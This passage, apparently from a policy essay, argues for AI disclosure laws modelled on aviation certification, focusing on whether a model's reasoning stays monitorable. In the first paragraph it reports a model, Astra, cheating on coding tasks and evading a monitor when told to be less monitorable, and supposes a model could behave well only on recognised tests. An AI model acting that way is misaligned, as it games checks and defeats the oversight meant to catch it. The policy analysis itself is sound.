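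Models may also affect their own scores. OpenAI asked Astra to be either more or less monitorable while it worked on coding tasks that could not be done honestly. The monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when Astra was told to be less monitorable, while Sol's results hardly changed. In principle, a model that recognised an official test could behave normally there and reveal less elsewhere. A very well-behaved model might have no score to compare with a legal minimum, because OpenAI does not report one for some tests if a model misbehaves fewer than three times.

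The 2020 aviation law mostly avoids these difficulties because it requires manufacturers to disclose information they already have, such as what a system does and what has changed, rather than a score. An AI law could likewise require developers to report whether any part of training scored a model's reasoning, whether a new design lets the model do more work without writing it down, and whether monitors have become less accurate since the last model. It could also require them to retain a model's reasoning from serious incidents and show it to approved investigators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each disclosed some of this already, so the information evidently exists.

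An aircraft manual describes how a system will behave, but such a law would not give anyone that information about a model. Disclosure alone also would not prevent a decline in monitorability. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft because of what its manufacturer reports, whereas OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and then itself decided that the model was fit to release.
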